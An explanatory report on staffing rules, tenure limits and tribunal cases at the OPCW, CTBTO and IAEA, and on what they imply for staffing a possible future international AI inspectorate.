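# Staffing, secondment and tenure limits in verification secretariats and a future AI inspectorate

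## Who works in a verification secretariat

A verification secretariat is the permanent staff that checks whether states keep a treaty. The treaty's member governments meet a few times a year to approve budgets and argue over disputes. Between meetings, the secretariat reads the declarations that states file, sends inspectors to check them, and reports back. Treaty documents often call it the technical secretariat, a term that covers all the organisation's salaried staff, including inspectors, but not the member states that govern it. Its professional staff are specialists and managers recruited internationally, on grades from P-1 to P-5, with directors above them. Support staff, known as the general service, mostly come from the host city.

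Staffing rules affect how well a secretariat can verify compliance. A cap on years of service limits how much experience an inspection team can bring to a factory inspection. If one government pays an inspector's salary, other governments have reason to question whose interests the inspector serves. Negotiators of an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same choices in a labour market where private companies pay far more than any international body.

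### Three organisations

Most of the evidence comes from one body in The Hague and two in Vienna. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned those weapons since 1997. Its staff verify the destruction of declared weapons and inspect ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making new ones. In its draft budget for 2025, OPCW (2024) listed 471 fixed-term posts, 295 of them professional. Standing inspectors, who work for the organisation full time, account for 103. Some of these posts may be vacant at any given time.

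The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, also keeps standing inspectors. Under its safeguards programme, staff use inspections, environmental sampling and other technical measures to verify that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the agency ran safeguards in 188 countries in 2022 and allocated them about $161 million of its regular budget of about $418 million. The agency's whole staff numbers in the low thousands, but many of them work on reactor safety, medicine and other programmes that involve no verification. The United States, 22 other countries and the European Commission also provide the safeguards staff with money, equipment and technical experts through support programmes.

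The third body is a preparatory commission, a temporary organisation of signatory states that builds a treaty body before the treaty is in force. States set up the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in November 1996, and its secretariat opened in Vienna the following March. It is still provisional thirty years later because the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 named states have ratified it. According to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, its main task is to build and run a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories to detect the shock waves, sounds or radioactive traces of a nuclear test. The CTBTO puts its staff at about 300 people from more than 90 countries, including seismologists, radionuclide experts, data analysts and software developers. It has no standing corps of inspectors because on-site inspections can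 begin only once the treaty is in force. Inspectors would then come largely from a list of people whom states nominate in advance.

Who a secretariat has to hire depends on whether it verifies a treaty mostly by sending inspectors or mostly by reading instruments. The OPCW is the clearest example of sending inspectors.

### One routine inspection

If a plant makes ordinary organic chemicals in large enough quantities, the Convention's annex on verification requires its government to declare it to the OPCW each year, stating where it is and roughly what it produces. Staff of the Declarations Branch, which has 24 posts, process the declaration. The secretariat later chooses plants to inspect, partly at random, and the annex requires it to give the government at least 120 hours' notice before the team reaches the site.

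When the inspectors arrive, plant staff brief them for up to three hours on the layout, the safety rules and the work in progress. The inspectors then have up to 24 hours, unless the government agrees to more. They must confirm that the plant's activities match the declaration, and in particular that it makes none of the chemicals on the Convention's strictest list, which includes the nerve agents.

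Inspecting chemical plants calls for at least two kinds of chemist. OPCW's recruitment notice *Inspector* (2017) lists them as analytical chemist and chemical production technologist. The technologist walks the production lines and checks whether the equipment suits the declared product. For example, a reactor may be the wrong size, or a plant that makes a mild solvent may have pipework fit for highly corrosive materials. The analytical chemist analyses any samples the team takes and has to distinguish readings that show a banned compound from those caused by a harmless related compound or a dirty instrument.

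Much of the team leader's job is diplomatic. The company may protect trade secrets, for example by covering a control panel or withholding a recipe, if it answers the inspectors' question another way. The leader decides on the spot whether the substitute is good enough. Accepting too little makes the inspection worthless, but a leader who presses too hard on an unimportant matter can damage relations with a government for years. Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team goes through its preliminary written findings with its hosts. The inspectors then have ten days to draft the final report. It must reach the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, within thirty days, along with any comments from the inspected state. Analysts in The Hague then compare it with the declaration and with earlier reports on the same plant.

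New inspectors already know the chemistry when they join, but they need years to learn what a normal plant looks like, because they can learn it only by seeing many plants. In the budget decision OPCW (2025), member states approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. If a team has four members (a rough assumption), each of the 103 inspectors would take part in about eight of the 210 inspections in 2026. At that rate, a new inspector would need two and a half years to see twenty plants. Individual numbers vary a good deal, because some inspectors are munitions specialists whom the OPCW may ask to join industry inspections on top of their main work.

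Leading a team takes even longer to learn, and it can only be learned in an inspectorate. Of the 103 inspector posts, 64 are at grade P-3 and 39 at the two grades above. In 2024 the OPCW advertised for experienced inspectors to lead missions. The jobs site Impactpool listed the post as *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, which suggests that the organisation was looking among its former employees. The same division has to stay ready for investigations of alleged chemical attacks and for challenge inspections, neither of which anyone can practise on a routine schedule. One state can demand a challenge inspection of another, but no state has yet done so.

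### What the Convention asks of recruits

Article VIII, paragraph 44 of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the basic rule on hiring. The paramount consideration in employing staff is to secure "the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity", and the Director-General must also pay "due regard" to the importance of recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". This wording comes almost word for word from Article 101 of the United Nations Charter. The same paragraph also requires that only citizens of member states serve and that the staff be no larger than the work needs. The staff regulations (OPCW, 2017) apply the same order of priority to transfers and promotions as well as first appointments.

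"Paramount" is a stronger term than "due regard". On the natural reading, a Director-General who has one clearly better candidate must appoint that person regardless of nationality, and may consider nationality only when choosing between candidates of similar merit. The secretariat can also seek a wider geographical mix earlier, by advertising in countries that send few applicants, without lowering the standard of competence. But the drafters did not define "similar", so a government that wants more of its nationals in the secretariat can nearly always argue that its candidate was close enough.

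Member states still invoke both parts of the formula. In the 2025 budget decision they urged the Director-General, in a single sentence, to give due consideration to geographical and gender balance and to act in accordance with paragraph 44. The OPCW has 193 member states and 103 inspector posts, so 90 countries would have no post even if the posts were spread as evenly as possible.

### Ways of filling a post

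A secretariat can employ people itself or borrow them. The table gives the usual terms, though the details differ between organisations and often between individual agreements.

| Form | Who pays | Who instructs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career contract | The organisation | The head of the organisation | Until retirement, resignation or dismissal |
| Fixed-term contract | The organisation | The head of the organisation | Until a set date, often renewable; at the OPCW normally up to three years at first |
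| Secondment (a temporary loan of an employee who keeps a post at home) | Often the home employer, sometimes the host, sometimes both | The host organisation, while the home employer controls the job to which the person returns | Usually one to a few years |
| Cost-free expert | A donor government | The host organisation, on a task agreed with the donor | As long as the agreed task |
| Junior professional officer (a graduate early in a career) | A donor government | The host organisation | Commonly two or three years |
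| On-call roster | The home employer between missions; normally the organisation during one | The home employer between missions; the mission leader during one | Days or weeks per call, though a name may stay listed for years |

The OPCW is a non-career organisation, which means that it gives only temporary appointments and expects people to leave, after seven years for most professional staff. The CTBTO describes a wider mixture. It hires short-term staff for up to 729 days and consultants, who do not count as staff, for up to 130 working days in total. Governments also provide cost-free experts and junior professional officers as gifts in kind.

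The columns on pay and on instruction matter most for independence, because one body can pay a staff member while another instructs them. Under the OPCW regulations, staff may neither seek nor accept instructions from any government, and they may accept pay from one only in exceptional cases and with the Director-General's approval. A cost-free expert in any organisation is likewise expected not to take instructions from a government, even though a government pays the salary. This arrangement may work well, but it depends on the expert's conduct and the donor's restraint, which other governments cannot easily observe.

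### What an AI inspectorate would have to check

As of December 2026, there is no AI inspectorate and no treaty for one to verify. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI. The UN's own news story, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reports that he asked states to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports a more demanding request, that states develop the framework within a year and put independent, credible oversight in place.

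The elements Guterres listed in Bridgetown include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. A day later he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). "Independent oversight" could mean a panel of scientists who read company reports or a salaried staff with a right of entry, and Guterres did not choose between them in these remarks. He leaves office at the end of December, so the choice falls to his successor and to governments.

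Inspectors' daily work is therefore a matter of inference, and it would depend on what an agreement limits. If it limits computing power, inspectors would have to count the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. These chips are small, easy to move and hard to tell apart from the outside. Inspectors would check serial numbers against the makers' sales records, confirm that the installed chips match those listed, and look for tampering with seals or monitoring devices. This work would suit hardware engineers and supply-chain auditors. It resembles nuclear accounting, in which IAEA inspectors compare the material that a plant has declared with what they find there.

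Data centres, the buildings that house the chips, are easier to find. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and their cooling equipment is visible from the air, so satellite analysts and electrical engineers could do part of the job from a distance. Inside, the inspectorate would want network engineers to check how the chips are connected, which a declaration giving only the number of chips would not show. Thousands of chips with very fast links between them can train one large model, while the same number with slower links are better suited to answering users' questions.

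A training run, the computation that produces a model, is harder to check. It often lasts weeks or months and leaves behind logs and saved copies of the partly trained model. An inspector could start from one saved copy, repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether the result matches the next copy. The two may not match exactly, because large parallel computations produce small rounding differences. Only people who have trained large models themselves are likely to judge well whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a false record. They would need to work with security engineers and cryptographers, since the developer will not let an inspector take away a copy of the model.

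Testing finished models requires a different mix of staff. To find out whether a model can help someone break into a bank's computers or make a pathogen, a team needs specialists in computer security and biology as well as machine learning. It also needs testers who are good at drawing out abilities that a model does not show at the first attempt. A poor tester will underestimate what the model can do, and readers could not tell from the report that the test was at fault.

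Few of these people would have led an inspection before. The inspectorate would also need team leaders who can negotiate access, lawyers, interpreters and a strong security office. The OPCW has 103 posts for inspectors and 44 for confidentiality and security. An AI developer's secrets are probably worth more to a thief than those of most chemical plants. If an AI inspectorate's staffing were roughly proportional to the OPCW's, the engineers whom industry pays so highly would fill perhaps a quarter of its posts.

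## Limits on length of service

The OPCW's seven-year rule is a tenure limit, which caps the total time a person may work for an organisation, however well they do the job. Governments argued for about three years over the number of years to allow, and then for nearly four more over when to start counting. Several of the people who lost their jobs went to court.

### The OPCW rule

Staff Regulation 4.4 of the OPCW opens with the non-career principle. The Director-General may extend a first contract, but no contract carries any expectation of renewal, and the regulation states that extension becomes "progressively more difficult". Extension depends on the person's performance and on whether the organisation still needs their particular skills. A contract ends automatically on its last day, and this does not count as a dismissal.

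The regulation limits all staff to seven years of service unless it provides otherwise. The Director-General may exempt locally recruited general service staff and linguists, such as translators and interpreters, if the organisation's needs justify it. For other staff, including inspectors, only the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all member states, can authorise longer service. The most senior officials serve an initial three years and may receive up to four one-year extensions, for a maximum of seven years.

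### Seven years or nine

The idea of a limit caused little dispute. Tatsuya Abe, a former researcher at Japan's embassy in the Netherlands, traces the negotiations in *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題* (2007), a Japanese study of tenure policy. In January 1996, more than a year before the Convention took effect, government experts in the OPCW's preparatory commission agreed to have a tenure policy. They agreed that first contracts should not exceed three years and that renewal should depend on performance.

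In September 1996 the head of the commission's secretariat proposed limiting total service to five years plus two, with another two in exceptional cases. The commission ran out of time to agree on a total, and the OPCW opened in 1997 with provisional staff rules and no limit on service.

The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states that oversees the secretariat between conferences, held the main debate in February 1999. The diplomat leading the talks proposed a limit of seven years, with one more in exceptional cases. According to Abe, member states wanted to stop staff from abusing contract extensions, keep the secretariat from becoming bureaucratic and ensure that it always had people available. The Director-General asked instead for nine years, served as three three-year contracts, with extensions where unavoidable. He argued that a shorter limit would make the secretariat less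 efficient, raise the cost of recruitment and training, and destabilise the organisation by making many people leave at once. The Conference set the limit at seven years on 2 July 1999.

The two extra years would have made a real difference to the secretariat's work. The limit initially covered about 350 professional staff. If all of them stayed for the full term and left at an even rate, 50 would go each year under a seven-year limit and 39 under a nine-year one. Staff in post would average three and a half years' experience under the seven-year limit and four and a half under the nine-year one. Early resignations would raise turnover and lower average experience in both cases.

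### Starting the clock

The Conference adopted the limit without deciding when the seven years began. Some governments wanted to count from May 1997, when the secretariat started work. The Director-General objected, because the first large group of recruits would then reach the limit together in 2004. The Council failed to agree in September 1999 and again in May 2000, and governments then lost interest for about two and a half years.

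In December 2002 a new Director-General reopened the question of when the limit took effect. The Council considered three dates: the OPCW's first day in April 1997, the adoption of the limit in July 1999, and the month of the Council's meeting, March 2003. On 28 March it chose July 1999.

That choice only postponed the mass departure to July 2006. The Conference therefore issued a tenure decision, OPCW (2003), a month after that choice, ordering that an average of one-seventh of the covered staff should turn over each year, beginning in 2003. To smooth the change, it let the Director-General keep some people past seven years, a power that was to expire on 1 January 2009. By then, the number of people still serving past seven years could be no more than 10% of the number of covered staff in post in July 1999, and by the end of 2009 nobody could be over the limit. Abe records that member states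 moved the final date to April 2012 in a December 2006 decision.

In 2003 the OPCW was less than seven years old, so nobody had served seven years there. To lose a seventh of the staff that year, the Director-General had to let go people who were still within the limit. The Conference confirmed that he could do so by declining to renew a contract at any time before the seventh year. One inspector might therefore leave after five or six years while a colleague stayed for eight. Abe puts the resulting turnover at 40 to 50 people a year and reports that the personnel office's workload doubled in 2003.

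An interim AI body would face the same problem if it hired most of its staff within a year or two and gave them all the same limit. It could spread the departures by giving its first recruits contracts of different lengths. Some would get less time than their colleagues, but they would find this easier to accept on joining than after five years.

### Arguments for a limit

Tenure limits are unusual. Most international organisations, including the United Nations, give at least some of their staff permanent contracts. The case for a limit rests on four claims, some much stronger than others.

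One argument for limiting service is that it keeps a secretariat from becoming bloated and rigid. Officials who stay for decades can build departments around themselves and defend procedures because they wrote them. Regular departures make both harder. But the number of posts depends on the budget, which member states approve, and a limit removes flexible officials along with rigid ones. It may also shift influence to those who stay longest, such as exempt support staff or diplomats from countries that keep the same specialists on a treaty for many years. Constant recruitment also requires administrative staff, as the OPCW's personnel office found in 2003.

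Supporters of a limit can also argue that it keeps expertise current. A chemist straight from industry probably knows today's production methods better than one who left a plant fifteen years ago. AI methods change within months, so an inspector's technical knowledge could be out of date well before the seventh year. But a newcomer from industry has no experience of inspecting, and training or a spell back in a company could refresh an inspector's knowledge without losing the inspector permanently.

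The harm a limit does also depends on the job. Abe points out that work in finance or international cooperation is much the same in many organisations, whereas verification and inspection are highly specialised, so a limit probably does more harm there. Abe suggests that states might one day apply different limits to different kinds of job. The OPCW's existing distinctions between jobs don't help its inspectors. The Director-General can exempt a translator or a locally hired secretary from the limit, but a longer term for an inspector needs a decision by the whole membership.

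In 1999 governments also worried that staff would come to treat renewal as a right. The regulation already rules out any expectation of renewal, so a fixed limit was hardly necessary in law for this purpose. In practice, the limit is useful because it provides an impersonal reason for someone to leave. Managers find it hard to tell a competent, long-serving colleague that the contract will end, and the limit spares them that conversation. A government that wants to keep a friendly official or remove an awkward one also has less to gain from lobbying when the departure date is fixed.

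That protection comes late, because an inspector needs at least one renewal before the seventh year. In the last year or two, the inspector also needs to find a new job, perhaps with the home government or a company in the industry. A single non-renewable seven-year contract would protect independence better than several short contracts that add up to seven years, but it would also make it harder to remove a recruit who turned out to be poor at the work.

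The remaining claim is that departures free posts for other nationalities. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) summarises a 2023 resolution in which member states asked the Director General to use retirements and the agency's rotation policy to recruit more people from developing and under-represented countries. The OPCW has far fewer inspector posts than member states, so it can give many countries a turn only if people leave.

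However, a vacancy helps only countries that have qualified applicants. Between June 2023 and June 2025 the IAEA received applications from 118 of its 122 developing member states, but about 90% of those applications came from 44 countries. Even with this objection, the claim is stronger than the others, because without vacancies no amount of recruiting abroad would change the mix of nationalities. But it concerns fairness between states, and the case that making experienced inspectors leave improves verification is weak unless their technical knowledge goes out of date quickly.

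### The same limit at three organisations

The CTBTO's preparatory commission set a seven-year limit within a week of the OPCW doing so. Its signatory states agreed early on that it should be a non-career organisation but could not agree on a maximum length of service. In August 1998 they adopted staff regulations that included neither the phrase "non-career organisation" nor a maximum length of service. The Executive Secretary, who heads the secretariat, then put the phrase and the seven-year limit into an administrative directive, an internal order that ranks below the staff regulations.

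The version he issued on 8 July 1999 offered professional staff an initial appointment of three years, then up to two more of two years each. It covered about 190 people and, according to Abe, made the need for turnover an important consideration at each renewal. In October 2002 the secretariat issued a legal opinion that the seven years ran from the commission's founding in November 1996. The CTBTO therefore counted service from before the rule existed, unlike the OPCW, which counted from the day it adopted the rule.

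The CTBTO's seven-year limit on service is still not in its main staff rules. *Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission* (2023) caps each fixed-term appointment at three years and directs the Executive Secretary to bear in mind the commission's "non-career nature", but it sets no limit on total service. A vacancy notice for a senior human resources post (CTBTO, 2026) gives the seven-year maximum as current policy. The notice links the limit to staff rotation and knowledge transfer and stresses succession planning. Rotation transfers knowledge only if the people leaving have had time to pass it on. If everyone had served exactly seven years, the commission would now be on about its fifth generation of staff.

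The IAEA's rotation policy also limits the normal tour of service for professional staff to seven years, according to a review of staff cases by The Law Office of Laurence C. Fauth (2005), but this limit is looser. Staff can begin a new tour if the agency selects them for a vacant post outside their division with unrelated duties, and some receive long-term contracts.

The agency's staffing figures show that the norm is loose. On 1 June 2025 the IAEA had 1,136 regular professional staff. A strict seven-year cap would remove all of them by the middle of 2032. The agency instead forecast 360 departures over that period, 277 through retirement and only 83 because the person already held a final fixed-term contract. The true total will be higher, since the forecast excludes resignations and contracts that managers later decide not to extend.

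Turnover at the agency is nevertheless fairly high. In the two years to June 2025, 249 people left, or about 11% of regular professional staff a year, compared with the 14% implied by the OPCW's one-seventh rule. The bigger difference is that the IAEA can keep a particular specialist until retirement. Of the 78 professional staff due to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, 30 work in its safeguards department, though some of them may have joined late in their careers.

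The OPCW keeps closer to its standard limit. In the tenure decision OPCW (2025), the Executive Council reaffirmed seven years as the maximum for professional staff, with limited exceptions. Up to 20 posts at any time may go to former staff who return for a second and final seven-year term, normally after at least three years away, so a person could serve for fourteen years in all. Under a separate power from 2023, the Director-General may extend the tenure of up to ten people by one year, for up to three consecutive years.

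If the Director-General used both powers in full, they would cover 30 posts, about a tenth of the professional total. An earlier exception covered only inspectors. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) let them return for up to three years after leaving, provided that those rehired made up no more than 20% of all inspectors at any time. The Council will review the newer rehiring scheme in 2027.

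### Staff before the tribunal

International organisations are generally immune from national courts, so staff of the OPCW, the CTBTO and the IAEA can take employment disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a court in Geneva that serves dozens of international bodies. The tribunal's early tenure cases arose largely because the OPCW and the CTBTO had hired people before they settled their rules on tenure.

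The first of these, Judgment 2315, concerned a CTBTO employee who had joined in March 1997. After two renewals, the contract ran until 30 April 2004, just over seven years. In March 2003 the secretariat told the employee that it would not renew again. The employee argued, among other things, that a cap on service conflicted with the staff regulation that made professional quality the main consideration in employment. The Tribunal disagreed and found that a tenure limit was lawful in itself. As Abe summarises the reasoning, the regulation sets the main criteria for recruitment, employment and promotion and does not deal with reappointment.

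The employee won on another point, which the Tribunal seems to have raised on its own initiative. An administrative directive does not become part of an employee's contract merely because the head of the organisation issued it. The contract must state the limit or refer to it, and this one did neither. In February 2004 the Tribunal set the decision aside for this error of law and for a breach of due process. It left the length of any extension to the Executive Secretary.

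Abe agrees with the ruling on contracts but warns that an amendment to an organisation's directives may have no effect under it on people whose contracts do not mention the amendment. A new body can avoid most of this problem by stating the limit and its starting date in the first letters of appointment.

The same employee also argued that the limit was retroactive, because the commission had adopted it in 1999 and counted service from before that date. The Tribunal applied a general test from an earlier case, under which a rule is retroactive if it changes someone's existing legal status, rights, liabilities or interests from a date before its announcement, but not if it only affects how the organisation will deal with them in future. The employee had a fixed-term contract with no right to renewal. The limit affected only the future decision on whether to renew, so in the Tribunal's view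 it took away nothing the employee already had.

Abe thinks this reasoning is incomplete. A tenure limit restricts how many times an organisation can renew a contract. Neither the CTBTO nor the OPCW could apply one in practice until it fixed the limit's starting date, which the CTBTO did in October 2002 and the OPCW in March 2003. Until then, each could refuse to renew a contract or renew it as often as it liked. Abe argues that staff therefore had an existing "right" to work without a ceiling on renewals, and that counting their earlier years took that right away. The organisations could still have let the same people go if they had another valid reason.

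A person hired in 1997 had some chance of staying on, and the limit reduced that chance to almost nothing. It is less clear that a chance of renewal amounts to a right. The Tribunal's own test also covers "interests", and an argument based on staff interests would probably have been stronger.

In Judgment 2407, the Tribunal ruled against six OPCW employees, five of them recruited as inspectors, who had joined in 1997 and 1998. In May and June 2003 the OPCW told them that it would not extend their contracts, most of which ended that June. None of them had served seven years. They could not use the argument that had won the CTBTO employee's case, because the OPCW had renewed their contracts in 2000 or 2001, after the seven-year limit had entered its staff regulations. The Tribunal held that the limit was already part of their terms of employment.

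They argued instead that the one-seventh turnover rule was not in their contracts, and that the OPCW had introduced it only about two months before those contracts ended. The Tribunal accepted that the turnover rule was separate from the limit and was not a contractual term. But it reasoned that once a limit applies, the organisation has to choose some way of carrying it out, and any way will be hard on somebody. It found that this one was not plainly irrational. None of the claimants had a right to renewal, so none had suffered a legal injury, and the turnover rule was reason enough not to renew their contracts. The Tribunal dismissed all six claims in February 2005.

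Abe objects that this gives the Director-General almost unlimited discretion. If turnover alone is a sufficient reason, the Director-General can end the employment of anyone whose contract is expiring, whether after two years or six, without explaining why he chose that person. Abe would also require an individual reason, such as performance or conduct. The Law Office of Laurence C. Fauth, which writes from the staff's side, complains that the Tribunal upheld the policy at the expense of staff's right to rely on their contracts. Both criticisms seem sound for staff who had not reached the limit, but for those who had, the date explains the decision.

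The Tribunal did set some limits on how the OPCW could use the turnover rule. In Judgment 2408, decided the same day, it ruled in favour of the OPCW's head of budget and finance, who had served only three years and was in open conflict with her director. The OPCW said it had declined to renew her contract because of the turnover rule. But her director's recommendation had not mentioned the rule, and there was no sign that anyone had compared her with other staff to apply it. The Tribunal found an abuse of authority and a lack of good faith, according to the summary in the legal yearbook (United Nations, 2005). It awarded her about nine months' pay, €25,000 in damages and €3,000 in costs.

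Another OPCW employee won later that year because of a clerical error. The OPCW was letting people go in order of arrival, and its data sheet gave this person's starting date as May 1997 instead of January 1998. The Law Office of Laurence C. Fauth reports an award of a year's salary, less other earnings, plus €25,000 in damages and costs. The Tribunal dismissed the other four OPCW complaints in that group. It also dismissed two later complaints about tenure policy, one against the OPCW (Judgment 2660, in Fauth (2008), *Semi-Annual Review International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 103rd Session*) and one against the IAEA (Judgment 2702, in Fauth (2011), *Semi-Annual Review International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal 104th Session*).

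An earlier IAEA case, Judgment 2437, concerned an exception to the limit. A senior employee had won a vacant post with different duties in another division, which under the rotation policy allowed a new tour of service. The agency refused to grant one, saying that the selection had to be competitive. The Tribunal found no such condition in the policy, and there was evidence that the selection had been competitive anyway. It awarded the employee three years' salary and benefits, plus €20,000 in damages and costs. Exceptions let an organisation keep people it needs, but it must apply them as written, even to employees it would rather not keep.

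## What the limit cost in institutional memory

Institutional memory is what an organisation can still do or recall after the people who learned it have left. Under a tenure limit, managers know years ahead when each inspector will leave. The damage from each departure depends on how much of the inspector's knowledge the organisation keeps.

### Records, skills and contacts

Written records survive staff departures best. The OPCW holds each plant's declarations, past inspection reports and letters about any dispute, and a new inspector can read them in the first week. A handover can preserve nearly all of these records if they are filed where others will look. They tend to omit the reasoning behind decisions. A report may record that a team leader accepted a sales ledger instead of looking behind a covered panel, but not why the ledger seemed good enough.

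Skill is harder to pass on because much of it is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. A technologist who has walked through fifty plants may sense that a storage tank is too big for the declared output before working out why. People learn this judgement by working beside someone who has it, and a handover leaves little time for that. At about eight inspections a year, an inspector who overlapped with a successor for three months would take the successor on two. The overlap also costs money, since the budget for a post normally covers one person at a time. If the OPCW's 103 inspector posts changed hands every seven years, about 15 people would leave each year. Paying both the outgoing inspector and the successor for three months each time would cost as much as employing nearly four extra inspectors.

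An experienced inspector also knows people, such as the official who can sort out a visa overnight or the plant manager who turns defensive when questions start with the accounts. The inspector can introduce a successor to them, but the successor has to earn their trust. Losing contacts probably matters less than losing skill, because national officials change jobs too. Some governments may even welcome the loss, because an inspector who has dealt with the same officials for fifteen years may find accusing them more awkward than a newcomer would.

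### How much experience a limit leaves

If an inspectorate has a fixed number of posts, recruits at a steady pace and keeps everyone for exactly T years, its staff's lengths of service are spread evenly between zero and T. The share of staff with at least k years' service is then 1 − k/T. Under a seven-year limit, for example, about 71% of staff have served at least two years.

Some inspectors also resign before the seven-year limit. If they resign at a steady rate of 10% a year, the chance that a recruit is still there after t years is e^(−0.1t), which falls to about one-half by the seventh year. Adding up these chances over seven years gives an average stay of (1 − e^(−0.7))/0.1, or about five years. Each post must therefore be refilled about every five years, so turnover is about 20% a year. Resignations account for half of that turnover and the limit for the rest.

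| | 7-year limit | 9-year limit | 20-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody resigns: share with at least two years' service | 71% | 78% | 90% |
| Nobody resigns: share with at least four years' service | 43% | 56% | 80% |
| 10% resign each year: share with at least two years' service | 64% | 69% | 79% |
| 10% resign each year: share with at least four years' service | 35% | 44% | 62% |
| 10% resign each year: average stay | 5.0 years | 5.9 years | 8.6 years |
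| 10% resign each year: annual turnover | 20% | 17% | 12% |

The harm is greatest in jobs that take longest to learn. Under a seven-year limit, most inspectors would be competent team members if that takes two years to learn, but fewer than half could lead a team if that takes four. Suppose managers picked teams of four at random and nobody resigned. About one team in nine would have no member with four years' service, compared with one in 26 under a nine-year limit. Managers can avoid this by putting an experienced person on every team, but those people then travel more and have less time to train others.

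A resignation rate of 10% may be too high for a body like the OPCW, because the IAEA's 11% a year covers all departures, including retirements. But OPCW inspectors have a stronger reason to leave early, since they must find another job by the seventh year and a good offer may come in the fifth. Those with the best offers are likely to go first. The limit therefore causes some resignations, and a calculation that treats them as independent of it underestimates how much institutional memory is lost because of the limit.

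An AI inspectorate might lose people to industry much faster. If a quarter of its specialists resigned each year, they would stay 3.3 years on average under a seven-year limit and 4.0 years without one. Only about one recruit in six would reach the limit. Abolishing the limit would therefore add little experience, and the inspectorate would gain far more by reducing resignations.

### People hired together leave together

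These percentages assume steady recruitment, which a new organisation cannot manage. If it hires 70 inspectors in its first year and all of them stay for the full seven years allowed, all 70 leave at once. Their replacements leave together in year fourteen, and the cycle repeats for as long as the rule lasts. Each time, inspectors with nearly seven years' experience are replaced by newcomers with none, who have no experienced colleagues to learn from when they most need them.

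Resignations spread departures more evenly over time. If 10% of the staff resign each year and the organisation replaces them as they go, about 35 of the original 70 remain to leave together in year seven. That group shrinks to about 17 in year fourteen and about nine in year twenty-one. But the organisation loses the experience of everyone who resigns early.

The OPCW adopted its one-seventh rule to prevent waves of departures, but the rule set only an average turnover across all staff under the limit. Departures could still bunch within one division, as they did among the inspectors twenty years later.

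### The departures of 2023

According to the OPCW's November 2024 decision on rehiring inspectors, 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their regular seven-year tenure in 2023. They made up roughly a third of the inspectorate. If departures had been spread evenly across years, the number would have been about 15. If team leaders hold the 39 posts above the lowest inspector grade, more than half of them reached the limit that year.

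The bunching may date from April 2016, when an earlier exception to the limit expired and the inspectors still serving under it had to leave. If the OPCW replaced them within a few months, the replacements would have reached the seven-year limit together in 2023. People hired to fill the 2023 gaps will likewise reach it in 2030.

In November 2022, OPCW member states noted that 21 team leaders would reach the tenure limit in 2023, and they forecast a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024. Normally the OPCW would have promoted junior inspectors to replace them. But the COVID-19 pandemic had kept the number of inspections low from 2020 to 2022, so too few junior inspectors had enough experience for promotion.

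The pandemic did this damage because inspectors gain little experience in post without inspections. At the usual pace, an inspector takes about two and a half years to see twenty plants. If inspectors' time in post were spread evenly up to a seven-year limit, 64% of them would have seen that many. If the number of inspections halved and stayed there, seeing twenty plants would take five years and the share would fall to 29%. A longer limit would have given inspectors time to catch up once inspections resumed.

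Richard Guthrie, an outside observer, also wrote that the limit had made some skills harder to retain. His daily reports in CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023) covered the five-yearly meeting where member states review the Convention, and recorded a number of governments' statements in favour of applying the limit more flexibly. He did not name the skills or point to an inspection that had suffered.

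The OPCW is clearly at risk of losing its skill in monitoring the destruction of large stockpiles. For its first quarter-century it watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States finished destroying the last of them in July 2023. Guthrie recorded calls for the organisation to keep the capacity to deal with new stockpiles if more countries join. North Korea, for example, has never joined and is widely thought to have a large one. An inspector recruited in mid-2023 will reach the limit in mid-2030. After that, hardly anyone on a first term will have watched a country destroy a large stockpile, though smaller jobs continue, such as destroying the weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China. New inspectors can learn to check ordinary chemical plants on the job, but they can't learn to monitor large-scale destruction that way because it has stopped. With a twenty-year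 limit, the OPCW could have kept a few people with this experience until the early 2040s.

It is harder to say how much the limit contributed to the 2023 shortage. The pandemic left fewer junior inspectors ready to lead, and without the limit most of the 21 team leaders could have stayed until more were ready. Either problem alone might have been manageable. The figures also come from texts that governments negotiated using the Director-General's reports, and the secretariat has wanted more freedom over tenure since 1999. The counts of departures are probably reliable, since staff records would expose an error, but they do not show whether inspections got worse.

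To measure the tenure limit's effect, researchers would need a comparison group, but no other inspectorate does the same work without a limit. The IAEA has a looser limit, but the results of nuclear inspections are not comparable with those from chemical plants. The OPCW could instead check whether its teams under first-time leaders submit more late reports, or leave more questions open, than teams under rehired ones. However, managers may send their best leaders to the most difficult plants, which would make experience look less useful than it is. The comparison would also leave out violations that every team missed.

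### Passing on what inspectors know

The OPCW was late to develop knowledge management, the work of keeping and sharing what staff have learned. When the Conference renewed the rehiring of inspectors in 2019, twenty years after it adopted the limit, its decision still referred to efforts "to build up a viable knowledge management system". The Conference asked the Director-General to use rehired inspectors for mentoring, cross-training and handing over knowledge, and to have them contribute to technical databases.

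In the extension decision (OPCW, 2023), member states also called for training in knowledge transfer and for sessions in which staff pass on what they know. Mentoring and joint work are more promising for inspectors because they can transmit tacit skill. A database is cheaper and reaches everyone, but it holds only what people are able and willing to write down.

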